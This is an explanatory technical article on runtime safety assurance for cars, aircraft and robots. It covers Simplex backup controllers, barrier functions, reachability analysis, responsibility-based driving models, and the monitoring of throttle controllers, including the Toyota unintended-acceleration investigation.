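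Small corrections seem better for a car that keeps to its lane all day, since a driver would soon tire of emergency braking. Switching to a backup controller is easier to justify when interventions are rare and people need to understand them. For example, the F-16's ground-collision system always rolls the wings level and pulls up, a manoeuvre pilots already know from training.

### Checking the plan instead of the controller

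The original Simplex architecture requires engineers to calculate the backup's recoverable region in advance. According to Mehmood and colleagues, a standard method exists when linear equations describe both the system and its limits, but no direct method exists otherwise. Cautious approximations are safe, but they cause the monitor to take control from the primary too early. The system can do some of the calculation while it runs. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Johnson, Bak and colleagues, 2016) combined advance calculation with predictions made during operation, and more than doubled the region that could be verified for an inverted pendulum.

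Black-Box Simplex, which Mehmood and colleagues developed, requires no advance proof for either controller. Its decision module always stores one complete plan that it has already checked. In each cycle, the primary proposes a single command, and the backup extends it into a sequence that should end in a safe state. For the car, the sequence might be to accelerate for a tenth of a second, brake until the car stops and then hold the brakes. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it as the new plan only if every state is within the limits and the last command can continue forever without breaking them.

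If the new plan passes, it replaces the stored one, and the decision module carries out the new plan's first command, which is the one the primary proposed. If the plan fails, or if the simulation takes too long, the decision module discards it and carries out the next command of the old plan. A backup that proposes nonsense therefore restricts the primary but doesn't endanger the system. The proof is again by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, the rest of a safe plan is still safe after each step, and only another safe plan can replace it.

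A decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy this proof but be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the primary keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves some safe continuation, the backup always finds one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real components will fall short of these conditions, so the primary will sometimes lose control unnecessarily.

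In one simulation, seven robots had to reach the opposite side of a circle, and the backup proposed a plan in which two of their paths would cross. The decision module rejected it and used the stored plan, which steered all seven to safety. In a harder test with twelve robots, the module rejected ten proposals. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

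The method still needs an accurate model and enough time to run the simulation. For the seven robots, a laptop could check a plan in about two milliseconds, even when the calculation included small random disturbances. Mehmood and colleagues also tested groups of up to 15 simulated F-16s, with neural networks as the backup. Their program simulated a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. The aircraft started more than 50 seconds' flight from the point where their paths crossed, so a real system would probably need much faster software.

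The stored plan is also a fixed list of commands, so it does not respond if wind pushes the aircraft off course halfway through. An ordinary backup would measure the deviation and correct it. In the robot simulations, a small initial uncertainty about speed caused a steadily growing uncertainty about position, because nothing in the list compensated for it. The decision module can allow for this by checking every position that the robots might reach, but it will then reject more plans, especially long ones.

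### Handing control back

In the early Simplex systems, a primary controller that had produced an unsafe command stayed disconnected until someone re-enabled it. This is reasonable for a program with a bug, but it may end a mission because of one bad command. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which leave the backup in control until a separate release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the danger signal stops.

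An unlatched system may switch rapidly between the planner and the backup, which engineers call chatter. The backup brakes for a tenth of a second and gains just enough margin for the planner to take over. The planner accelerates, and in the next cycle the backup has to brake again. The safety proof still holds, because each switch happens inside the recoverable region, but the car jerks towards the wall, its brakes wear out and its passengers feel ill. A latched system avoids this by waiting for a fixed time, a particular state or a person's approval before it returns control to the planner.

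Another remedy is to require more room for returning control to the primary than for taking it away. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover that drives between obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. That distance includes 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of required clearance and a centimetre for the sensors' blind spots. The primary gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover takes five cycles at full speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so the backup will not have to take over again immediately.

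Distance alone doesn't show whether the primary will repeat its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore also propose simulating the primary for several steps and returning control only if none of its commands would trigger another switch. Safety doesn't depend on either rule, because the decision module still checks every command after the primary returns. A badly chosen rule can cause more interruptions or a longer wait, but not a collision.

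The Neural Simplex architecture also tries to correct the primary controller's mistake. The primary is a neural network, and it keeps calculating commands while the backup drives. The system simulates the result of each command, and a training program heavily penalizes the network for every one that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. The network can then learn from dangerous actions that the real machine never carries out.

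Training the network on the backup's safe commands would teach it to imitate a controller designed for safety rather than performance, and may not even make it safe. When Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum, they replaced each dangerous command with a safe one and trained only on the safe one. All 1,000 test runs of each network ended with a command from which the backup was not guaranteed to recover. No runs ended this way when the training penalized dangerous commands.

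Retraining also worked for the rover, reducing the number of test runs with such a command from 100 to 8 in 1,000. But the training examples come from a simulation that uses the same model as the decision module. If the model does not include ice, the network won't learn to drive on ice, and the safety guarantee won't cover ice either. Retraining can therefore make interventions rarer without strengthening the guarantee.

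### From research to engineering practice

The standards body ASTM International issued F3269 in 2017. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it was the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft and was based on the Simplex architecture. They add that the second edition, issued in 2021, allowed other kinds of filter. The standard gives manufacturers and regulators a common design to discuss, but regulators still have to accept it as a way of meeting the safety rules, and manufacturers still have to justify each aircraft's model, sensors and backup.

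F3269 also allows several backups, because an aircraft may have to avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Each backup may be safe by itself, but they can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, climbing to avoid the ground may carry it out of that area.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle such conflicts. An integrated system accounts for all the dangers together, so when it avoids another aircraft, it chooses only manoeuvres that also clear the ground. It can find better solutions, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. A modular system keeps a separate monitor and backup for each danger and deals with the most urgent one first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify and replace the modules separately, but the decision module becomes harder to verify, and the aircraft may break a less important limit while escaping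 a greater danger.

*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024), by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, expresses the Simplex architecture in a mathematical language that combines a computer's separate decisions with the continuous motion of a machine. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified the general argument. To apply it to a particular system, engineers have to show that their monitor and backup meet its conditions, but they can leave the primary unspecified, even if it is a learned model. The paper demonstrates the method on an automatic brake for a car.

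## How is the boundary of safe operation calculated?

Every design in the previous section depends on a boundary. The decision module needs a way to identify the states from which the backup can still recover, and a filter that corrects commands gradually needs a measure of the remaining margin. For a car approaching a wall, the boundary can be calculated with a line of algebra. For an aircraft in gusty wind, it can take a large computation, and for a car in traffic, it also requires agreed assumptions about how other drivers may behave.

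### Permitted states and safe states

Engineers start with the rules that the system must never break and write each one as a quantity that must not fall below zero. The states that satisfy every rule form the constraint set. For a state *x* and a single rule *φ*, this is

*A* = {*x* : *φ*(*x*) ≥ 0}

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that fly in formation and must stay at least 30 metres apart, so *φ* is the distance between them in metres minus 30. At 31 metres they obey the rule, but they may be closing too fast to avoid breaking it.

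A useful boundary therefore has to enclose states that the system can remain among. A set *S* is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves:

*x*(*t*₀) ∈ *S* ⇒ *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀

If *S* also lies inside the constraint set, the system will never break a rule. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 225 metres to stop if its controller never brakes harder than 2 m/s², but only 75 metres if the controller can brake at 6 m/s². If the car is 100 metres from a wall, it can stop in time only with the second controller.

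The viability kernel is the largest part of the constraint set that any available control strategy can make forward invariant. This is the safe set defined in the first section. Engineers usually calculate smaller sets, either because the exact kernel is too hard to find or because the set they calculate depends on a particular backup, as the recoverable region of a Simplex system does.

### The car and the wall

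For a car at distance *d* from a wall, moving towards it at speed *v* and able to brake at *b*, the viability kernel is

*S* = {(*d*, *v*) : *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*)}

If the car is standing still or reversing, any distance of zero or more from the wall is safe. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance both shrink at *v* metres per second, so the difference between them stays constant. A car that starts braking with enough room therefore stops in time, but if it starts one metre short, it reaches the wall still needing another metre to stop.

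Real brakes take time to act. If the delay is *t*, the car first covers *v*·*t* at its old speed, and the total stopping distance becomes

*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*b*)

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a half-second delay before it brakes at 6 m/s², covers 15 metres during the delay and 75 metres while braking, so it needs 90 metres to stop. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², it needs 15 + 150 = 165 metres. With 90 metres of clear road, the car can therefore drive safely at up to 30 m/s in the dry but only about 22 m/s in the wet.

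### Control barrier functions

The stopping distance determines where full braking must begin. To correct commands gradually, a filter also needs a limit for the states inside the boundary, and a control barrier function provides one. This function *h* of the state is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the car, ignoring delay, it can be the margin *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

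Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the method to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a system stays inside such a set exactly when *h* is not falling at any point on the boundary. A filter that applied only this rule would do nothing until the car reached the boundary and would then need full braking at that instant. The modern condition covers the whole set. It is the general form of the limit on a shrinking margin from the previous section:

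d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The designer chooses the positive number *α*, which was 1 in the earlier example. On the boundary, where *h* is zero, the condition is the same as Nagumo's.

To apply it to the car, let *a* be the acceleration. The distance falls at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *a*, so

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*

Putting this into the condition and solving for *a* gives the highest acceleration that the filter will allow:

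*a* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

At 30 m/s, with *b* = 6 and *α* = 1, a car 120 metres from the wall has a margin of 45 metres and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 90 metres, the margin is 15 metres and the car must brake at 3 m/s² or harder. Other values of *α* change when the filter intervenes and how abruptly, but all those in the table are safe if the model is right:

| Distance to wall | Margin *h* | Limit if *α* = 0.5 | Limit if *α* = 1 | Limit if *α* = 2 |
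|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 45 m | Brake at 1.5 m/s² | Accelerate at up to 3 m/s² | Accelerate at up to 12 m/s² |
| 105 m | 30 m | Brake at 3 m/s² | Hold speed | Accelerate at up to 6 m/s² |
| 90 m | 15 m | Brake at 4.5 m/s² | Brake at 3 m/s² | Hold speed |
| 75 m | 0 m | Brake at 6 m/s² | Brake at 6 m/s² | Brake at 6 m/s² |

Finding a suitable *h* is harder than choosing *α*. The obvious choice, *h* = *d*, does not work because its rate of change is −*v*, which the pedals cannot change instantly. Ames and colleagues describe a version of the method that uses higher derivatives of *h*, and they used it to make a simulated two-legged robot place its feet on stepping stones. They also give a way to construct *h* for machines with limited actuators. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, follows it from each state and sets *h* to the smallest margin along the way. For the car, the manoeuvre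 is full braking and the margin is smallest when the car stops, so *h* is again *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

Few machines have such a simple formula. A computer can simulate the manoeuvre instead, but the filter also needs to know how *h* changes with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. Another method searches for a polynomial that meets the conditions, but the resulting safe set is often smaller. Finding a suitable barrier function is NP-hard, according to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026), so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

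Ames and colleagues also prove that a controller that satisfies the condition will bring the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the safe set. The controller needs some control power in reserve to do this. At 70 metres and 30 m/s, the car's margin is −5 metres and the formula requires braking at 7 m/s², which is impossible if the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s². Designers can create a reserve by calculating *h* with weaker braking than the car has.

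### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis can find the boundary without anyone guessing a formula for *h*. Backward reachability starts from the states that break a rule and works back in time to find every state that could lead to them despite the best possible control. For two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, the result includes every combination of positions and headings from which one pilot could force a violation even if the other responded as well as possible.

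*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the calculation as a game. One player chooses the controls and tries to avoid the forbidden states, while the other chooses the disturbances, such as wind, and tries to reach them. The disturbance player knows what the control player is doing at each moment. Real wind does not react to a pilot, but the guarantee has to cover whichever possible wind is worst for the controls the pilot chooses.

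In the usual method, a computer divides each state variable into small steps, which gives a grid of states, and stores a value for every point on the grid. The value starts as the present margin *ℓ*, such as the distance to the wall. The computer then works backwards one time step at a time. In nearly the notation of Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, the value of state *z* at step *k* is

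*V*(*z*, *k*) = min{*ℓ*(*z*), max over *u* of min over *w* of *V*(*z*′, *k* + 1)}

where *z*′ is the state that follows from control *u* and disturbance *w*. The formula takes the present margin or the best margin that the controller can guarantee from the next step onwards, whichever is smaller. After enough steps, *V* is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both players play perfectly, and the states with a positive *V* are safe for the whole period.

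For a car moving towards the wall without disturbances, the result is again *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If a gust or a slope can weaken the braking by up to 1 m/s², the boundary at 30 m/s moves from 75 metres to 90.

The method works for almost any kind of motion, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 steps per variable, a car described by position and speed needs 10,000 points, while a machine with six variables needs a trillion. The calculation often took minutes or hours, so engineers used to run it in advance and store the result for the controller to look up. The stored boundary is out of date as soon as the wind, the obstacles or the machine differs from the assumptions in the calculation.

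Faster hardware and software now make it possible to recalculate small problems during operation. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a pursuit problem with four variables in 16 milliseconds on a workstation's graphics processor, using 31 steps per variable. With 51 steps it took 0.22 seconds, too slow for most control loops. The coarser grid is imprecise, since each step covers more than six metres of a 200-metre range. Weekly and Bayen stress that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The car model that Sahin and colleagues use has eight state variables, and a grid with 31 steps for each would have about 850 billion points and fill 3.4 terabytes.

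Larger systems need approximations. Some problems split into parts that a computer can solve separately. The system can also simulate only its backup manoeuvre from the present state, as Black-Box Simplex does, so it does not have to map the whole boundary. To account for disturbances, Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that computes a box containing every state the system might reach, using one simulation with twice as many variables. The box also contains states that the system cannot reach, so the monitor will sometimes intervene too early.

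Neural networks avoid the grid by learning *V* from sampled states. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, tested this on problems with up to 80 dimensions and ran a learned filter on a radio-controlled car. But a learned boundary can be wrong in places, because according to *ConDR* (2026), such methods give the exact value only in the limit where the network's error vanishes everywhere. *ConDR* therefore trains its network to overestimate the unsafe region, which should make the remaining errors less dangerous. Feng and Sahin treat their learned boundary as uncertified and judge it by tests.

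### Keeping a safe distance in traffic

Unlike walls, other cars move, and no boundary can protect a car from everything they might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a busy motorway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. Any of them could hit it, and it would have no room to escape, so it could rule out a collision only by staying off the road.

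The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the more modest aim that an automated car should never cause a collision and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. They based their approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on the legal duty of care and on common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

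For a car that follows another in the same lane, RSS assumes a particular worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as *b*max. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, and may even accelerate at up to *a*max in the meantime. It then brakes at *b*min or harder until it stops. The smallest safe gap is the difference between their stopping distances, or zero if the difference is negative:

*d*min = *v*r*ρ* + ½*a*max*ρ*² + (*v*r + *ρa*max)²/(2*b*min) − *v*f²/(2*b*max)

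Here *v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a*max is 2 m/s², *b*min is 6 m/s² and *b*max is 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.25 metres during the response time, as it accelerates to 31 m/s, and another 80.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 56.25 metres. The required gap is therefore about 39 metres, or 1.3 seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

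When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must wait no longer than the response time before braking at *b*min or harder, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again. This is called the proper response in RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b*max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises this rule and a similar one for cars that approach each other head-on. In the head-on case, both cars must brake, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the one on the wrong side of the road to brake harder.

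RSS also requires little computation. The car calculates a limit for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest, so adding neighbours increases the computation far less than it would with a reachability grid. This works only because the definitions never require contradictory actions. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached from behind, that rule could conflict with the rule to brake for the car in front.

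### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

Two years later, the chipmaker Nvidia published a similar model in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019). The model gives every road user a safety procedure, which for a car usually means braking firmly and following the road. A car's claimed set is all the points in space and time it could occupy while braking at least as hard as the procedure requires. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must carry out their safety procedures or do something at least as good.

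For one car following another, the Safety Force Field gives a result close to that of RSS. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car's safety procedure brakes at 6 m/s² and the front car's maximum braking is 8 m/s², the claimed sets touch at a gap of 75 − 56.25 = 18.75 metres. Each road user must allow for its own delay, and half a second adds 15 metres. The RSS figure is about five metres larger still because RSS allows for acceleration during the response time.

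The two models differ more when cars change lanes. RSS calculates distances along the lane and across it separately. Nistér and colleagues object that a rule that requires at least one of these distances to be safe would stop a car from edging diagonally into a slow, crowded lane. In such traffic, the car is partly in front of its neighbour before it has a full gap. Claimed sets combine both directions, so they permit the manoeuvre if the paths stay clear. They can also represent people who move unpredictably. A child's claimed set, for example, can cover running in any direction.

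### Assumptions about other drivers

The proofs of both models depend on what other people do. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the RSS proof requires every vehicle involved, including those the automated car does not control, to meet certain constraints. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, compares a reckless driver who cuts in to a comet that hits the road. Either may lead to a collision, but RSS does not hold the automated car responsible.

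Passengers may care more about avoiding a crash than about who is to blame for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car on the road can be absolutely safe, and that human drivers also rely on reasonable assumptions. They add a rule that a car must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, even if someone else is to blame. With this rule, RSS takes account of other people's mistakes, but it does not guarantee that the car will avoid the accidents they cause.

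A related objection concerns the numbers. The assumed braking of the car in front has a large effect on the gap, and so on how many cars a road can carry. The following figures use the same values as before and assume that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap at 30 m/s:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
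| 8 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |
| 10 m/s² | 50 m | 1,950 |
| Unlimited | 95 m | 1,080 |

A rear car that assumes the car in front can brake without limit has to treat it as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would prevent normal traffic, and propose that regulators set reasonable values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow. The car in front may still brake harder than the rear car is allowed to assume. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a rear car keeping the 39-metre gap can hit it at nearly 12 m/s (42 km/h) while obeying RSS exactly.

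When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their paper, the industry had a standard for faults in a car's electronics but none for the safety of its driving decisions. IEEE 2846, a standard issued in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include. It doesn't set values for them, so manufacturers and regulators still have to settle the hardest part of the disagreement.

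### The price of a safety margin

Every uncertainty moves the boundary further from the wall. The figures below are for the car at 30 m/s, and each row adds one allowance to those above it:

| Allowance | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None: full braking at 6 m/s², at once | 75 m |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds | 90 m |
| Errors of up to 2 metres in distance and 1 m/s in speed | 98 m |
| Wet road that halves the braking | 178 m |

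Each allowance is reasonable by itself, but together they make the car brake about 88 metres, or almost three seconds, before it has to when the road is dry and the sensors are accurate. A system designed for all the worst cases at once is very safe, but it often intervenes unnecessarily.

The car can avoid some of this by estimating the road's friction and adjusting the boundary, provided the estimate is good. Sahin and colleagues tested the effect of bad estimates in simulation, using a controller deliberately tuned to drive so fast that the car left the track in every run without a filter. With a filter that used the correct friction coefficient, a measure of grip, the car stayed on the track in all 30 runs at each level they tested between 0.52 and 1.32.

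Errors of about 0.1 in the friction estimate did no harm. At a true friction of 0.92, an error of 0.2 in either direction caused the car to leave the track in about 40 per cent of runs. An overestimate makes the filter intervene too rarely. Sahin and colleagues attribute the failures with an underestimate to commands that suit a slippery road but can take a car with more grip off the track. On a slippery surface, with a true friction of 0.72, overestimating was worse. The car left the track in 73 per cent of runs when the filter used an estimate of 0.92, and in 17 per cent when it used 0.52.

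A cautious assumption about one quantity is therefore not always safe. If a car can only brake in a straight line, assuming less grip just makes it brake earlier. On a bend, the car can leave the track on either side, and the correction depends on the model. Sahin and colleagues also tried a filter that used the worst friction value within 10 per cent of the estimate. It kept the car on the track in every run. On track layouts that were not used to train the network, it reduced the average speed by 3 per cent at a friction of 0.92 and by 8 per cent at 0.6.

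They then tested the filter on a full-size car. A professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor on dry pavement, and the filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, even when the filter assumed a friction coefficient of 0.80 or 1.00 instead of the measured 0.92. The calculation did not include the car's width, so a wheel could cross the line without breaking the rule.

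A racing filter's interventions matter less than those that interrupt a pilot. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system ranked preventing collisions only third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

In 1995, to find an acceptable margin, the designers had test pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Hobbs and colleagues report the resulting criterion, which is that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still succeed. For the car at 30 m/s, the same criterion would allow the brakes to act from 120 metres, 45 metres before full braking becomes unavoidable. The delay and the sensor errors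 in the table fit within those 45 metres, but the allowance for a wet road does not. F-16 pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which causes fewer needless recoveries but gives less protection.

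## Who checks the monitor?

A safety margin gives no protection if the monitor that enforces it has stopped working. The proofs for Simplex systems and barrier functions assume that the monitor's program runs as written, on a processor that calculates correctly, with a working connection to the brakes. Any of these can fail, often with no effect at first, because a good primary controller seldom needs the monitor.

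### Failures that stay hidden

The monitor beside the car's planner can fail in two ways. It can brake on a clear road, in which case the driver notices at once and takes the car to a garage. It can also lose the ability to brake, perhaps because a relay has stuck, and the car then drives as before. This second kind is called a latent failure because it stays unnoticed until the protective layer is needed.

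The better the planner, the longer a monitor's latent failures can go undetected. If the planner makes a dangerous mistake every month, a failed monitor will be discovered within weeks, probably through a crash. If it makes one every twenty years, the monitor can be broken for most of the car's life while the owner believes the car has two layers of protection.

One remedy is to add a second monitor that checks the first. Engineers call monitors chained when each one checks the one below it. However, the chain has to end somewhere, so nothing checks the top monitor.

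### Three levels in an engine controller

In most combustion-engine cars built since the early 2000s, sensors read the accelerator pedal and a computer, rather than a cable, opens the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. A fault in that computer could make the car accelerate by itself. According to the engineering blog post *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen found that they were all guarding against this in nearly the same way and agreed on a standard. The standard divides the work into three levels.

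Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the pedal, works out how much torque (turning force) the driver wants, and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition. It also checks its own sensors for impossible readings.

Level 2 is a smaller program that calculates the highest torque allowed for the pedal position and compares it with an estimate of what the engine is delivering. Suppose the driver presses the pedal lightly and level 2 permits 100 newton metres. If the engine delivers 90, level 2 does nothing. If a bug in level 1 makes the engine deliver 240, and the excess lasts longer than a set time, level 2 limits the engine or cuts its power. Level 2 can be much simpler than level 1 because it does not have to make the fine adjustments that keep the engine smooth and economical.

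Both programs normally run on the same processor, and a damaged processor could make the same error in each, so comparing their results would miss it. Level 3 therefore uses a separate chip. The chip sends the processor a number, and the processor runs a test calculation on it using the same kinds of instruction as level 2. The processor must return the correct answer within a set time. After several wrong or late answers, the chip cuts the power to the throttle motor.

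The processor also checks the chip by occasionally sending a wrong answer on purpose and verifying that the chip's error count goes up. Without this test, a fault that made the chip accept every answer would remain latent.

The chip's questions test whether the processor calculates correctly, so the chip needs no information about engines. The questions don't test whether level 2 has the right limits. If an engineer has entered 300 newton metres where the limit should be 100, the processor will answer every question correctly and still permit a dangerous acceleration. The scheme has spread beyond engines. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, another engineer's overview, draws on experience with a controller that does not manage a combustion engine.

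### Watchdogs, lockstep and self-tests

A simpler check is a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that restarts the processor if the count reaches zero. The software regularly resets the count before that happens. If the program crashes or gets stuck, the resets stop and the processor restarts.

A watchdog detects only the failure of the code that resets it. An engine computer runs many separate tasks, and if a small timer routine resets the watchdog, that routine can keep running after the task that reads the pedal has stopped. It is better to have the lowest-priority task reset the watchdog, because that task gets no time when the processor is overloaded. But a stopped task uses no processor time, so the lowest-priority task will run as usual after another one stops. To detect that failure, every important task has to report that it has run, and the software should reset the watchdog only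 when it has received all the reports.

Lockstep processors catch calculation errors much faster. Two cores on one chip run the same program, and a circuit compares their outputs at every step. Designers often delay one core by a couple of clock cycles so that a brief electrical disturbance hits the two at different points in the program. Lockstep does not protect against software bugs, because both cores execute the same faulty instructions. The command and monitoring halves of an A320 computer run different programs partly for that reason.

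Self-tests at start-up check for damage that normal operation would not expose. The computer writes patterns to its memory and reads them back, and it can briefly cut the power to an actuator to confirm that the shut-off path works. In a car, a latent failure that the tests cover can go undetected for at most one journey. A chemical plant may run for years without a restart, so its operators have to schedule the tests.

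### How often to test

A proof test checks a protective layer by operating as much of it as is practical. To test the trip that stops flow into an overfull tank, technicians might raise the level in the sensor's chamber and see whether the valve closes. The interval between tests determines how long a latent failure can last.

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance that the trip is dead at time *t* after a good test is about *λt*. That chance starts at zero and reaches *λT* just before the next test, at time *T*, so its average is half of the final value:

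average probability of failure on demand ≈ *λT*/2

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective layer does not act when it is needed. Its average is approximately *λT*/2, where *λ* is the rate of dangerous failures and *T* is the time between tests. Suppose the trip suffers two dangerous failures per million hours, or about one every 57 years. Yearly testing gives 0.000002 × 8,760/2, which is about 0.9 per cent. Monthly testing of the same equipment gives about 0.07 per cent. The approximation holds while *λT* is small. With no test for ten years, it gives 8.8 per cent, while the exact figure is 8.3 per cent.

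Real tests miss some failures, such as a valve that closes in the test but would leak under full pressure. Technicians may also have to disconnect the trip during a test, which leaves the tank unprotected if the plant keeps running. The table shows both effects for the same trip. The middle column assumes that the test finds 90 per cent of failures and that the rest remain until an overhaul after ten years.

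| Testing | Perfect test | Test finds 90% of failures | Perfect test, trip disconnected for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.88% | 1.66% | 0.89% |
| Monthly | 0.07% | 0.94% | 0.21% |

Past a certain point, making a test more thorough helps more than running it more often. Monthly testing is twelve times better than yearly testing if the test is perfect, but less than twice as good if the test misses a tenth of the failures. If each test takes an hour, monthly testing also leaves the tank unprotected for longer because of tests than because of failures.

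### What NASA found in Toyota's throttle

A long dispute over Toyota cars shows how hard it can be to establish whether a monitor works. Drivers reported that their cars accelerated when they weren't pressing the pedal, and some blamed the electronic throttle, which Toyota had introduced on the Camry in the 2002 model year. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA to look for an electronic cause.

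As NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes it, the design had several of the checks above. A main processor calculated the throttle command, and the throttle motor had power only while both this processor and a second one enabled it. Each processor had a watchdog, and the processors exchanged a regular "heartbeat" signal. If either pedal sensor indicated that the driver had released the pedal, the system cut the fuel to limit the engine to 2,500 revolutions per minute. But the second processor did not recalculate the throttle command.

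NASA's engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code from the 2005 Camry and tested six cars whose owners had complained. They found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. They did identify two ways the throttle could, in theory, open wide without the car recording a fault. One was a malfunction of the main processor that the monitoring did not detect. The other was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together looked like a real press of the pedal.

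The first fault of such a pair could be latent. In a pedal from one complainant's car, a tin whisker (a hair of metal that grows out of tin plating) had connected the outputs of the two sensors. If this happened while the car was parked, and the driver then started the engine with the pedal partly pressed, the car recorded no fault. Pressing the pedal slowly then gave a jerky response and could open the throttle fully. Releasing the pedal always closed the throttle, so the whisker alone did not make the car accelerate out of control, but the two sensors could no longer check each other. NASA found no sign in repair records that such faults were common enough to explain the complaints.

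NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof did not rule them out. The US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, omitted that caveat. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes his announcement that "there is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

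### The Bookout trial

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota responsible for a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry. According to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013), it was the first jury in these cases to hear extensive evidence from embedded software experts. One of them, the software engineer Michael Barr, testified for the plaintiffs after a team had studied the source code for about 18 months.

In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr presented the jury with a theory in which a corrupted value in memory could stop any of the main processor's 24 tasks. One of them, known at the trial as Task X, calculated the throttle command from the pedal position and also contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had listed. If Task X stopped, the throttle could stay at its last setting, and the fuel cut that should have limited the engine would stop working too.

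The watchdog should have detected the failure. NASA had reported that the lowest-priority task reset the watchdog, but Barr said that a timer routine did, and that the watchdog could never detect the death of most tasks. When engineers killed each of the 24 tasks in test cars, 15 of the deaths went undetected in at least one test. In one test with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the throttle stuck, the car passed 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

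The monitoring chip had a different weakness. Its checks could compare the throttle with the command, but after Task X died they had no information about what the driver wanted. One further check could detect the problem, but only when the driver pressed or released the brake. In a test where the brake was already on when the task died, the driver had to release it completely before the check acted. Barr instead proposed simply restarting the computer whenever the driver is braking and the throttle isn't closing.

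Toyota had not reviewed the chip's software. A Toyota engineer testified that the company did not receive the source code from its supplier, and NASA had not seen it either. Barr also said Toyota had told NASA that the main processor's memory could correct hardware errors, when it could not. If he was right, NASA had assessed the car's computer as better protected than it was.

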